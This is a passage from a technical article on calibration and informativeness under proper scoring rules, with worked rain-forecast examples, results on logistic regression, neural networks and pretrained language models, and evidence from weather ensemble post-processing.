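| B exaggerating (99% / 1%) | 0.0361 + 0.16 | 0.196 | 0.429 + 0.500 | 0.929 |
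| C (80% / 20%) | 0 + 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 + 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Reversed (20% / 80%) | 0.36 + 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.832 + 0.500 | 1.332 |

B has a better score than A by both rules, so a proper score does not give strict priority to calibration. Pohle explains that lowering the expected score means *jointly* minimizing miscalibration and maximizing resolution, whereas the traditional principle maximizes sharpness *subject to* calibration. The two approaches agree when every candidate is calibrated, because the candidates' expected scores then differ only in refinement error.

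If B exaggerates further and says 99% and 1%, the two rules rank the forecasters differently. B's Brier score of 0.196 is still better than A's, but B's log score of 0.929 is much worse. B would beat A by the Brier score even at 100% and 0%, with 0.20, but A has the better log score once B's higher forecast passes about 96.4%. Under each rule, one unit of calibration error adds as much to the score as one unit of refinement error, but the rules measure the same forecasts in different units. Going from 95% to 99% raises B's calibration error by 60% under the Brier score and triples it under the log score.

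No single rate of exchange between calibration and informativeness suits everyone, because people use forecasts for different decisions. Any decision that depends on a forecast creates its own proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is whatever the decision ends up costing. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the calibration error under such a rule is exactly the extra cost of taking the forecasts at face value instead of correcting them. For the organizer of the daily fair, trusting B's exaggerated forecasts cost $5 a day more than correcting them when the tent rented for $90, so B's calibration error was $5 a day. With the tent at $60, correcting the same forecasts would have saved nothing, so the calibration error was zero.

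Two proper rules can even rank the informativeness of two calibrated forecasters differently. Suppose forecaster D knows the outcome on 30% of days, half of them rainy, and says 50% on the rest. D is perfectly calibrated, and so is C. D's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, worse than C's 0.16, but D's log score is 0.7 × 0.693 = 0.485, better than C's 0.500. Foster and Hart construct a similar pair, in which one calibrated forecaster does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by the spherical score, another proper rule.

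Calibration depends less on the choice of rule than informativeness does. Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every proper rule with bounded penalties. The log score is unbounded, so their result does not cover it. This is a modest argument for treating calibration separately, since people who use different rules will mostly agree on what counts as calibrated but may disagree about which forecast is most informative.

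Bröcker shows that if a forecaster is calibrated and has all the information in another's forecasts, the other cannot have a better expected score under any strictly proper rule. C meets this condition relative to A and to both versions of B. When the better-informed forecaster is miscalibrated, as when B is compared with A, no general ranking exists.

### Two meanings of "trade-off"

The claim that training trades calibration for informativeness may mean that training increases calibration error but reduces refinement error by more. Proper scores always allow this exchange, and it can be worthwhile. Suppose two forecasters in the town are each calibrated and always say 80% or 20%, one from looking at the sky and the other from a barometer, and that their errors are independent both on rainy days and on dry days. A third person averages their forecasts. When both say 80%, the average is 80%,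 but it rains on 94% of those days, because two independent signs of rain are stronger evidence than one. The average is therefore underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.014. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that averaging calibrated forecasts usually does not produce a calibrated one. But the average also separates the days better, with a refinement error of 0.118, so its Brier score is 0.131, compared with 0.16 for either forecaster alone.

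The same words can also mean that no available forecaster is best on both qualities. The exchange rate matters only in that case. For example, if a model could learn only A's forecasts or the 99% and 1% version of B's, training on the Brier score would produce B's and training on the log score would produce A's. If the model could also learn C's forecasts, training on either score would produce those, because C is best on both qualities.

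Pohle thinks such choices are common in practice, because using more information often means risking more miscalibration. In Pohle's example, a quantity is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The forecaster observes the predictable part with some noise and reports the observation as the forecast. If the noise has a variance of 2, the expected squared error is 3, whereas ignoring the observation and always forecasting zero gives an error of 2. The observation still helps if the forecaster recalibrates by dividing it by 3, which removes all 1.33 of the calibration error and leaves an error of 1.67.

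So the trade-off in this example exists only for a forecaster who cannot recalibrate, which may describe many real forecasters. Choosing the right divisor requires knowing how noisy the observations are. Pohle points out that few people keep the records they would need to find this out, and that the world may change in the meantime. The tension that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* describes is also practical, because A has to get only one frequency right, while C has to get two right and has half as many days from which to learn each.

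### The argument that no trade-off need arise

If a model can learn every recalibrated version of each forecaster it can learn, it doesn't have to trade calibration against informativeness. By the theorem of Berta and colleagues, optimally recalibrating the forecaster with the lowest refinement error removes its calibration error and leaves its refinement error unchanged. The result is perfectly calibrated and is also the most informative forecaster available.

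Training on a strictly proper score also leads to such a forecaster. A forecaster with the lowest expected score must be calibrated, because otherwise recalibrating it would lower the score. It must also have the lowest refinement error, because otherwise the recalibrated forecaster from the last paragraph would have a lower score. A model that reaches the minimum therefore satisfies even the strict priority for calibration, although its training did not impose that priority.

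The argument requires that the model family can adjust its own forecasts, but the family doesn't have to contain the true probabilities. A model without information about the sky still becomes calibrated by forecasting A's 50%.

A version of the argument holds even when outcomes follow no fixed pattern and the forecaster has to recalibrate day by day. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) shows that a single procedure can correct another forecaster's probabilities as outcomes arrive, approaching both calibration and that forecaster's refinement error as fast as the best known speed for each goal separately. This holds for the Brier score and all other proper scores whose penalties change smoothly enough with the forecast.

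For trained models, the argument depends on four assumptions.

1. The model family allows recalibration. B's forecasts need only a simple correction, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 0.47 and turns 95% into 80% and 5% into 20%. In many neural networks, rescaling the last layer does this. A model without that freedom may have to choose between calibration and informativeness, and even a model that can make simple corrections may be unable to make the one it needs. According to Berta and colleagues, Błasiok and colleagues showed in 2023 that a yes/no classifier is perfectly calibrated if no recalibration can improve its score, but this covers all recalibrations, and real training tries only some of them.

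2. The average score on the training cases stands for the expected score on new ones. Suppose the training record contains only three cloudy days. There is a 51% chance that it rained on all three, and a model free to choose any probability would then learn to forecast 100% on cloudy days. Its training score would be perfect for those days, and its expected log score on new cloudy days would be infinite. Larger models face a milder form of this problem, and Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error on held-out cases often reach their minimum at different points in training.

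3. The training steps follow the expected score. A training algorithm may reweight or rescale individual scores before using them, and this can move the optimum even if the original rule is proper. If the algorithm counted every rainy day twice, for example, the best forecasts under the Brier score would be 89% on cloudy days and 33% on clear ones.

4. The score is the whole reward, and the forecaster cannot influence what is scored. Suppose a developer subtracts from the Brier score a small bonus for boldness, equal to a tenth of the distance between the forecast and 50%. The best forecasts then become 85% and 15%. No bonus is necessary if a forecaster can pick its own questions, since it can lower its average score by picking easy ones. A forecaster who can affect the outcome may do better by making the event more predictable than by learning more about it.

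If only the first assumption fails, training still finds the lowest total score the model family can achieve. The trained model then has a lower refinement error than any better-calibrated forecaster in the family, by at least as much as its extra calibration error. Someone who puts calibration first may still prefer the better-calibrated forecaster. If one of the other assumptions fails, the model may end up with B's forecasts when the family could have produced C's, losing calibration without becoming more informative. Overconfidence in a trained model, such as the electricity-price models, therefore shows a trade-off only if one can also show that correcting it within the same model family would have made the forecasts less informative.

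## Models that cannot recalibrate themselves

The argument that there need be no trade-off assumes that a model can adjust its own forecasts. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of the argument still holds when a model can make only some adjustments. They were responding to a common belief that training on a proper score is enough to make a model calibrated. For example, the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, said that logistic regression gives well-calibrated forecasts by default because it directly optimizes the log score, but this is false in general.

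Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no recalibration improves its expected score. This is because the best replacement for a stated probability of rain p is c, the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster states p. Replacing p with c strictly improves the expected score unless p already equals c, in which case no replacement helps.

To meet the condition, a model only has to reach a point where relabeling its forecasts would not improve its score. Forecaster A meets it, although A's score is far from the best possible. Unlike logistic regression, decision trees can relabel their forecasts freely, because they sort cases into groups, give each group one probability, and can change any group's probability during training.

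### A logistic regression that gives up calibration

Logistic regression forecasts a yes/no event by making the logarithm of the odds a straight-line function of the inputs. With one input x, the forecast is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b)),

and training chooses the slope a and the intercept b.

In the example by Błasiok and colleagues, the two outcomes, 0 and 1, are equally common. We can think of outcome 1 as rain and of x as an instrument reading. On dry days x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 1, and on rainy days anywhere between −1 and 3. A quarter of all readings are below −1, where it never rains, and another quarter are above 1, where it always rains. The remaining half fall in the overlap, where the chance of rain is 50%. The true probability of rain is therefore a staircase in x with two steps, from 0% to 50% and from 50% to 100%. Only the days in the overlap are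 uncertain, so the best possible log score is half of ln 2, or 0.347.

No logistic curve has the shape of a staircase. By symmetry the best intercept is zero, and the expected log score for slope a is

¼ ∫ ln(1 + e^−ax) dx, with x running from −1 to 3.

A steeper slope lowers the penalty when x is above 1 but raises it on the rainy days when x is negative. The two effects balance at a slope of about 1.45, where the score is 0.424. The resulting forecasts run from about 1% to 99%.

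These forecasts are miscalibrated almost everywhere. At x = 0.9 the model forecasts 79% when the true chance is 50%, and at x = 1.1 it forecasts 83% when rain is certain. Every forecast between 19% and 81% should be 50%, every higher one should be 100%, and every lower one should be zero. The average gap between forecast and frequency, which is the ECE computed without bins, is 0.118.

The model has lost no information, however. The curve always rises, so each forecast corresponds to exactly one value of x, and replacing the forecasts according to the rule in the last paragraph would recover the true probabilities. The refinement error of the fit is therefore 0.347, the same as for the true probabilities, and the rest of its score is calibration error.

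| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |
| Best logistic regression | 0.0778 | 0.3466 | 0.4244 |
| Best tree with one split | 0 | 0.4774 | 0.4774 |
| True probabilities | 0 | 0.3466 | 0.3466 |

The logistic family includes the constant forecast of 50% (slope and intercept both zero), which is perfectly calibrated. Training does not select it because its log score is much worse. No other member is calibrated, since a logistic curve with a nonzero slope keeps all the information in x and could be calibrated only by matching the staircase, which it cannot do. No member is therefore best on both calibration and informativeness, and optimizing the log score trades calibration for informativeness. If giving priority to calibration means weighting it more heavily, calibration error would have to count about 4.5 times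 as much as refinement error before the constant forecast came out ahead.

The tree in the table can split the readings only once. It scores best by splitting at 1 and forecasting 100% above and 33% below. It is perfectly calibrated, as expected of a tree, but it scores worse than the logistic regression because it gives readings of −2 and 0 the same forecast. A tree with two splits recovers the true probabilities. The ability to recalibrate guarantees calibration within a model family, but it does not make that family better than another.

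Logistic regression can shift or stretch the log odds of all its forecasts together, which would have been enough to correct forecaster B's forecasts. At the best fit, no such adjustment helps any further. The correction that would help is a step function, which logistic regression cannot apply.

### Gentle recalibrations

Real models can rarely make every possible recalibration, and exact calibration is too fragile a target anyway. If the slope in the example were 0.001 instead of 1.45, all the forecasts would lie between 49.9% and 50.1%, making them practically the same as the constant forecast. But each would still correspond to a single reading, so the ECE without bins would be 0.25, compared with zero for the constant forecast.

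Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only gentle recalibrations, which replace a forecast v with v + η(v), where η(v) never changes by more than v does. Such a recalibration can move 49% and 51% to 48% and 52%, but not to 0% and 100%. The *post-processing gap* is the most that a gentle recalibration can improve the Brier score.

The *smooth calibration error*, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008, is the largest possible value of

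E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))],

where η must again be gentle and must stay between −1 and 1. The function η acts as a set of weights on the forecaster's errors. If the weights could jump freely from one forecast to the next, the maximum would be the ECE. Because they can change only gradually, opposite errors at nearly equal forecasts cancel. With a slope of 0.001, the smooth calibration error is only about 0.0001.

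The two quantities bound each other:

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

The proof takes a few lines. Replacing f with f + η(f) lowers the expected Brier score by

2E[(y − f)η(f)] − E[η(f)²].

The first term is at most twice the smooth calibration error, and the second only reduces the saving, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, if η attains the smooth calibration error e, then scaling η by e gives a saving of 2e² − e²E[η(f)²], which is at least e² because η stays between −1 and 1.

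Forecaster B, who says 95% and 5% when the truth is 80% and 20%, has a smooth calibration error of 0.0675. A gentle recalibration can repair B completely, so the gap is B's whole calibration error, 0.0225. This lies between the lower bound of 0.0046, the square of the smooth calibration error, and the upper bound of 0.135, twice the smooth calibration error. Neither bound can be tightened in general. A forecaster who always says 60% when it rains on half of all days has a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a gap of exactly 0.01, which equals the lower bound. A forecaster who knows tomorrow's weather but says 51% before rainy days and 49% before dry ones has a smooth calibration error of 0.0049 and a gap of 0.0097, just under the upper bound.

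The smooth measure also leaves out the large gain available to that last forecaster from an unrestricted recalibration to 100% and 0%, which would improve the Brier score by 0.24, about 25 times the gap. The logistic regression has a milder form of the same problem. Błasiok and colleagues call it severely miscalibrated, yet its smooth calibration error is only about 0.012, because overconfidence just below 81% and underconfidence just above it largely cancel. A gentle recalibration would improve its Brier score by about 0.013, and the full staircase by 0.022.

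For the log score, the bounds fail if the recalibration acts directly on the probabilities. Suppose the true chances of two kinds of event are 10% and 90%, and a forecaster's probabilities for them approach 0% and 100%. The smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the possible improvement in log score grows without limit. Błasiok and colleagues get similar bounds for the log score, and for a wide class of other proper rules, by applying gentle recalibrations to the log odds, which most neural networks compute just before their final probability.

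Forecasts with a small smooth calibration error can still lead users to bad decisions. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) explain that this error is within a factor of two of an idealized distance to the nearest calibrated forecasts. They also show that it can be arbitrarily close to zero even when recalibration would improve some bounded proper score from 1 to 0. Suppose a forecaster says 49% before every rainy day and 51% before every dry one. The smooth calibration error is 0.005, but anyone who carries an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not makes the wrong choice every day, whereas swapping the two numbers would make every choice right.

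One remedy, which Gopalan and colleagues extend from earlier work, is to add random noise to the forecasts before acting on them. With noise of up to seven percentage points in either direction, the umbrella carrier is wrong on 57% of days instead of all of them, close to the 50% that would result from a calibrated forecast of 50% every day. The noisy forecasts are guaranteed to do nearly as well as any calibrated forecaster close to the original one, with an excess loss on the order of the square root of the smooth calibration error.

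*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies how much decision-makers could gain from a chosen class of recalibrations, such as those that never reverse the order of two forecasts. It proves that the possible gain for that class is small exactly when a matching measure of calibration error is small, although one may be as large as the square root of the other. Requiring this gain to be small is a weaker standard than full calibration, but it is closer to the corrections people actually make.

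### Why deeper networks may escape

Each layer of a neural network transforms the output of the layer before it. A recalibration maps one number to another, so a few extra layers at the end of the network can compute it, at least approximately. In the rain example, these layers could flatten the log odds between −1 and 1 and steepen them outside that range. The deeper network's family then contains recalibrated versions of the shallower network's forecasts, whereas logistic regression's family lacks recalibrated versions of its own.

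Błasiok and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about training with a penalty for complexity. Suppose training finds the member of the family with the lowest value of

expected Brier score + λ × complexity,

where λ is a small positive number. Suppose also that the family contains every gentle recalibration of each of its members, and that recalibrating a member never adds more than 1 to its complexity. If complexity counts layers, for example, the second condition says that one more layer is enough.

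Let f be the forecaster that training produces. If a recalibration improved f's Brier score by more than λ, the recalibrated forecaster would have a lower Brier score plus penalty, and training would have produced it instead. The post-processing gap of f is therefore at most λ, and its smooth calibration error is at most the square root of λ, or 0.01 when λ = 0.0001. The theorem does not require f to be close to the true probabilities.

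Applying this theorem to networks in use is heuristic. Engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps using a few cases at a time, and nobody has proved that this method finds the minimum in the theorem. Błasiok and colleagues give reasons to expect a similar result. Many researchers suspect that gradient descent favors simple functions, as if it included a complexity penalty. Engineers who could noticeably improve a network by adding a layer would probably have done so. And recalibration may be such a simple change for a deep network that gradient descent makes it during training. They call this last idea speculative. They also assume unlimited data, so their analysis does not cover overfitting.

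*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result about networks of a fixed size, without a penalty. *Multicalibrated* forecasts are calibrated overall and within many subgroups of cases, here those that a network with k nodes can identify. If a network of size n is not multicalibrated, adding about k nodes can correct this and lower the Brier score by a definite amount. The best achievable Brier score lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so it can drop by that amount only a limited number of times as n grows. The network with the best score must therefore be multicalibrated at all but a limited number of sizes.

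If k is 10 and the tolerated error is 0.1, there are at most 1,200 exceptional sizes. That is a small share of the possible sizes for networks with millions of nodes, though the theorem doesn't identify the exceptions. The theorem also covers only what networks of a given size can represent, and leaves open whether gradient descent finds the best one.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025) bring the theory closer to actual training in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*. They replace the abstract complexity penalty with a common one based on the squared size of the fitted function, and they assume a finite sample instead of unlimited data. They bound the smooth calibration error on new cases by the sum of three terms. The first depends on the penalty's weight and on how far training stopped from its minimum, the second on the richness of the model family,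 and the third on the sample size.

Fujisawa and Futami's results also suggest that the condition on recalibration is hard to meet. They study kernel methods, which forecast each case from its similarity to the training cases. With the Laplace kernel, a popular measure of similarity, the family contains its own gentle recalibrations when there is a single input, but not when there are more. With the Gaussian kernel, also popular, it lacks them even for a single input. They can still prove that the smooth calibration error shrinks in these cases, because the families are flexible enough to approximate the missing recalibrations, but the guarantee improves more slowly with data. Failing the exact condition is therefore a reason to suspect a trade-off, but does not prove that there is one.

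*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) looks at the training steps. For the Brier score, the direction in which training should move each forecast depends on the forecast minus the outcome, and the same difference appears in the smooth calibration error. The paper uses this connection to analyze boosted trees, boosted kernel methods and two-layer networks. Modern language models are much deeper, so the theory still relies on the heuristics for them.

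### Pretrained language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Pretraining produces a *base model* by minimizing the log score of these probabilities on a large body of text. Companies usually train this model further before releasing it as an assistant.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short version of the recalibration argument for base models. Take all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Let m be the total probability that the model gives them and t their true share of the text. Now multiply the model's probabilities for these texts by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. Apart from a constant, the log score becomes

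ln(1 − m + sm) − t ln s.

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is m − t. If m and t differ, a slightly larger or smaller s improves the score. A model at a minimum must therefore have m = t, provided that its family can approximate such a rescaling. Kalai and colleagues note that this is a weak kind of calibration because it concerns one threshold, while ECE covers every forecast. They also reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning.

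A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so the training score applies to it directly. Free answers can express the same meaning in different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and pretraining doesn't score the meaning itself. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether base models are calibrated about meanings anyway. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, answers with a 70% share should be right 70% of the time.

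They proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when it cannot improve its log score by raising or lowering the probability of all the strings in the largest group by an amount that depends on its confidence. For example, if a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering the probability of its favored answer would improve its score. The theorem is the counterpart of the earlier result for yes/no forecasts.

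The rest of their explanation is partly conjecture. They assume that pretraining has already made every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They argue that an adjustment is easy to learn if the model can tell, before producing its first token, how its answers would divide among the possible meanings. For this second claim, they prove only that a small addition to such a model could represent the adjustment, not that training would find it.

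Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture's predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and questions on trivia and mathematics. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. More accurate models were no better calibrated, which fits the theory, since calibration requires a model to predict its own tendencies, not the right answer.

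Base models lost their calibration on mathematics and became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. The proposed explanation is that a model cannot predict its answer before it has done the reasoning, so it cannot adjust its early tokens accordingly. To test this directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. The models whose answers the add-ons predicted best were also the best calibrated. As with the logistic regression, a correction exists that would improve the score, but the model cannot easily compute it.

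Further training also produced miscalibration, usually overconfidence. In one lineage based on Mistral 7B, a version fine-tuned on example answers with the log score stayed fairly well calibrated. After it was trained further with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from comparisons between answers and does not use a proper score, it was clearly miscalibrated. That failure has a different cause, because the training goal had changed.

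Some evidence from inside the networks also fits the idea that the last layers compute a recalibration. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes units in the final layer that widen or narrow the distribution over next tokens while barely changing which token is most likely. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, examined several open models on a multiple-choice test and found a phase in the later layers in which the models correct their confidence. Neither finding shows that training has made every correction that would help.

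### Calibration over long texts

Good forecasts of single tokens can add up to a badly calibrated forecast of a whole text. If a forecaster is calibrated, the log score expected from its own probabilities equals its actual log score. Forecaster C's expected and actual scores are both 0.500, while Forecaster B, which forecasts 95% and 5%, has an expected score of 0.199 and an actual score of 0.640. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) applied this check to base models in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, comparing a model's *entropy*, its average uncertainty while it writes its own text, with its log score on human text.

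The models' entropy and their log score on human text were close at the start of a passage. As the models wrote more, their entropy rose, while the log score stayed level or fell slightly. A model learns from human text but has to continue from its own, so one odd token can lead to more. In theory, if ε measures a model's distance from the true distribution, the discrepancy at token t can be as large as ε + √(εt). With ε = 0.001, that is about 0.03 at the first token and 1.0 at the thousandth. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that, in the worst case, a nearly optimal log score gives little control over the text a model generates.

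Larger models were not much better. For encyclopedia articles and stories, Cao and colleagues found that the error fell roughly as the model's size raised to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have only about 11% less error. For computer code, the power was about −0.3, so a model ten times larger would have about half the error.

People who use these models usually lower the *temperature* setting, which makes likely tokens even more likely at each step. In the experiments, this reduced the entropy but worsened the log score on human text, because the models gave too little probability to less common wordings. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had the same two effects. For these models, calibration and the training score do trade off, at least with the methods in use.

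In theory, a model can be recalibrated without this trade-off by applying the temperature once to the probabilities of whole texts instead of at every token. Earlier work by Mark Braverman and colleagues showed that this can correct the entropy without worsening the log score, but it requires adding up probabilities over every possible text, which no computer can do. Cao and colleagues prove that an approximation requiring less computation would also work, given accurate predictions of how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each candidate token. It lowers the probability of tokens that would make the rest more uncertain. This version is still impractical, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. The two goals are therefore compatible in principle, and the trade-off in long texts comes from the difficulty of computing the right correction.

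## Forecast distributions of the wrong shape: evidence from weather forecasting

The logistic regression in the rain example lost calibration because it could fit only one kind of curve. Similarly, many models that forecast a quantity can shift a distribution and make it wider or narrower, but cannot change its shape. Weather forecasting offers good evidence on the effects of this limitation, because meteorologists have trained such models with both the CRPS and the log score and can check them against years of observations.

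### Correcting a weather ensemble

Weather services run a physical model of the atmosphere several times from slightly different starting conditions. These runs form an *ensemble*, typically of 5 to 50 members, and the differences among them give some idea of how uncertain the forecast is. Raw ensembles tend to be biased and to have members that differ too little, so observations fall outside the ensemble's range too often. A statistical model trained on past forecasts can correct both faults.

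In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed a simple model of this kind. Its forecast is a normal distribution with

mean = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ

variance = c + dS²,

where x₁ to xₘ are the members' forecasts and S² is the variance among them. The number a corrects the bias, the b's give each member a weight, and c and d turn the ensemble's spread into a realistic uncertainty. For forecasts two days ahead in the Pacific Northwest, the researchers fitted these numbers to the most recent 40 days of data. The resulting forecasts of sea-level pressure had a CRPS 16% lower than the ensemble's after a simple correction for bias.

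Statisticians had usually fitted such models by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the log score. The 2005 paper minimized the CRPS instead, because the log score is very sensitive to outcomes with low forecast probability. Under a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the error, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to it. If an error doubles from three standard deviations to six, the error-dependent part of the log score rises from 4.5 to 18, but the CRPS rises only from 2.4 to 5.4 standard deviations. A few days with large errors can therefore cause a model trained on the log score to widen all its forecasts.

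The results fitted this explanation. Intervals that should have contained the temperature 66.7% of the time contained it 72.7% of the time after log-score training and 68.6% after CRPS training. The corresponding figures for pressure were 68.1% and 65.9%. The CRPS-trained temperature intervals were also narrower, averaging 5.4 degrees against 5.9. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that CRPS training was clearly better, and many meteorologists adopted it.

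### Why the two scores disagree

With enough data, both scores lead to the same forecasts if the model family contains the true distribution. If the family has the wrong shape, the scores lead to different approximations of the true distribution.

Suppose a forecaster's temperature errors in the town follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree on 90% of days and 3 degrees on the other 10%, and nobody can tell in advance which kind of day it will be. Taken together, the errors have a taller peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. If the model can state only a normal distribution centered on zero, training sets only its standard deviation. Training with the log score gives 1.34 degrees, the standard deviation of all the errors together, while training with the CRPS gives 1.12 degrees.

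| Stated interval | Coverage after log-score training | Coverage after CRPS training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.5% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| 99% | 97.5% | 96.3% |

Neither model is calibrated. CRPS training gets the middle of the distribution nearly right but makes the 90% intervals too narrow, while log-score training makes both the 50% and the 90% intervals too wide. Both models underestimate how often the largest errors occur, because no normal distribution can match both the tall peak and the heavy tails of the error distribution.

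The CRPS-trained model is sharper but no more informative. Each model repeats a single distribution every day, so their refinement errors are equal. When forecasts vary, multiplying all the standard deviations by a constant also leaves the refinement error unchanged, because different forecasts stay different, which makes the change a one-to-one recalibration. So when two training scores produce different widths, the narrower forecasts are not evidence that a model has traded calibration for informativeness, since it may only have the wrong width.

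### Three shapes at eleven stations

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, tested whether the choice of shape explains the disagreement in practice. They used 581,076 pairs of temperature forecasts and observations from 11 stations in central Europe between 2011 and 2016. The forecasts came from the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and were for 6 to 96 hours ahead. For each of the 311 combinations of station and forecast horizon, they fitted a separate model with each of three distributions: the normal; the logistic, which has somewhat heavier tails; and Student's t, which has an extra parameter for how heavy its tails are. They fitted every model twice, once with each score, and tested it on data not used in the fitting.

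At a station in the Alps, the normal models behaved much like the ones in the town. CRPS training gave narrower 90% intervals than log-score training at every horizon. At some horizons those intervals covered too few observations, while the log-score intervals covered too many. The PIT histogram for log-score training had a hump in the middle. The one for CRPS training was flatter in the middle but had peaks near both ends, where the tails were too light.

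With Student's t distribution, training on either score gave almost identical intervals at this station, and both PIT histograms were nearly flat in the researchers' example of forecasts 24 hours ahead. Across all stations and horizons, switching from the normal distribution to Student's t improved the log score for 97% of models trained on it, and the CRPS for 80% of models trained on that score. For forecasts 18 hours ahead, however, the tails of Student's t were slightly too heavy, and the logistic distribution gave nearly perfect calibration.

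A simulation with known true values shows where the disagreement comes from. Gebetsberger and colleagues generated 5,000 ensemble forecasts, drew the observations from logistic distributions, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they fitted a normal model, fitting with either score typically recovered the true relationship between the ensemble and the center of the distribution, and how fast the uncertainty grew with the ensemble's spread. The two fits differed in one constant, which sets the overall width. The fits therefore used the ensemble's information equally well, and recalibration could remove the difference between them.

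When the researchers fitted a logistic model, CRPS and log-score training gave similar results, though log-score training was slightly more precise. Extra data did not help the normal model, whose PIT histogram was still uneven with 50,000 forecasts. If CRPS and log-score training give clearly different forecast widths on a large data set, the assumed distribution probably has the wrong shape, and a better shape can improve both calibration and the total score.

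### A mixture that gives up calibration

Training sometimes produces a miscalibrated forecaster even when the model family contains a calibrated one. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, constructed an example in which each outcome follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a center between −3 and 3. The model has to combine two forecasters. The first is the unfocused forecaster from the earlier simulation, whose PIT histogram is flat. The second uses the correct center and the correct distribution above it, but spreads the outcomes below it twice as widely as it should.

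Training adjusts only the weight given to each forecaster. On 100,000 simulated outcomes, the first forecaster had a log score of 1.53 and the second 1.58. The best mixture gave the first a weight of 72% and scored 1.52, but its PIT histogram was not flat. Giving the first forecaster all the weight would have kept the histogram flat and worsened the log score by only 0.01.

Splitting the scores into their two parts shows what the model gained in exchange. The unfocused forecaster mixes the correct distribution with a shifted copy. If these are centered on 0 and 1, nobody can tell which center is the true one, so the forecast loses some information, and nearly all of its score is refinement error. By contrast, the second forecaster's distribution in the mixture changes width exactly at the true center, so someone who knew how the mixture worked could find that center and replace the forecast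 with the ideal one.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfocused | 0.02 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
| Right above the center only | 0.16 | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| Best mixture | 0.10 | 1.42 | 1.52 |

Training thus raises the calibration error by 0.08 while reducing the refinement error by 0.09. This is a real trade-off, since no mixture is best on both parts, and it is a poor one for most users. Anyone who takes the forecasts at face value gains only 0.01, and only someone who can work out the correction gets the rest of the benefit.

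### Adding a penalty for miscalibration

Wilks (2018), in *Enforcing Calibration in Ensemble Postprocessing*, warned that minimizing a proper score does not guarantee calibration and proposed penalizing miscalibration during training. The quantity to minimize becomes

average score + γ × miscalibration,

where γ sets how much extra weight calibration gets. This puts the weighted reading of "calibration first" into practice. Wessel and colleagues measure miscalibration by sorting the PIT values from smallest to largest and comparing them with evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The average gap is zero if the histogram is perfectly flat.

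In the simulation, increasing γ raises the weight on the unfocused forecaster from 72% toward 100%, which restores the flat histogram but slightly worsens the log score. If the family had contained the true distribution, the penalty would have changed nothing in the long run, because that distribution has both the best expected score and a miscalibration of zero.

Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that a flat PIT histogram is a weak requirement, but explain that stricter kinds of calibration are generally too hard to compute during training. The penalty also slows training because it depends on all the forecasts together. Engineers usually train neural networks on small batches of cases, which give unstable estimates of miscalibration.

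The same idea can be applied to extreme events, which matter most to many users. A forecaster is *tail calibrated* above a threshold if outcomes exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply and, when they do, are as far above it as the forecasts imply. Analysts check the second condition with a PIT histogram for the upper part of the distributions. In the simulation, the second forecaster is tail calibrated because its forecasts are correct everywhere above the center. Penalizing tail miscalibration therefore moves the mixture toward the second forecaster, whereas penalizing overall miscalibration moves it toward the first.

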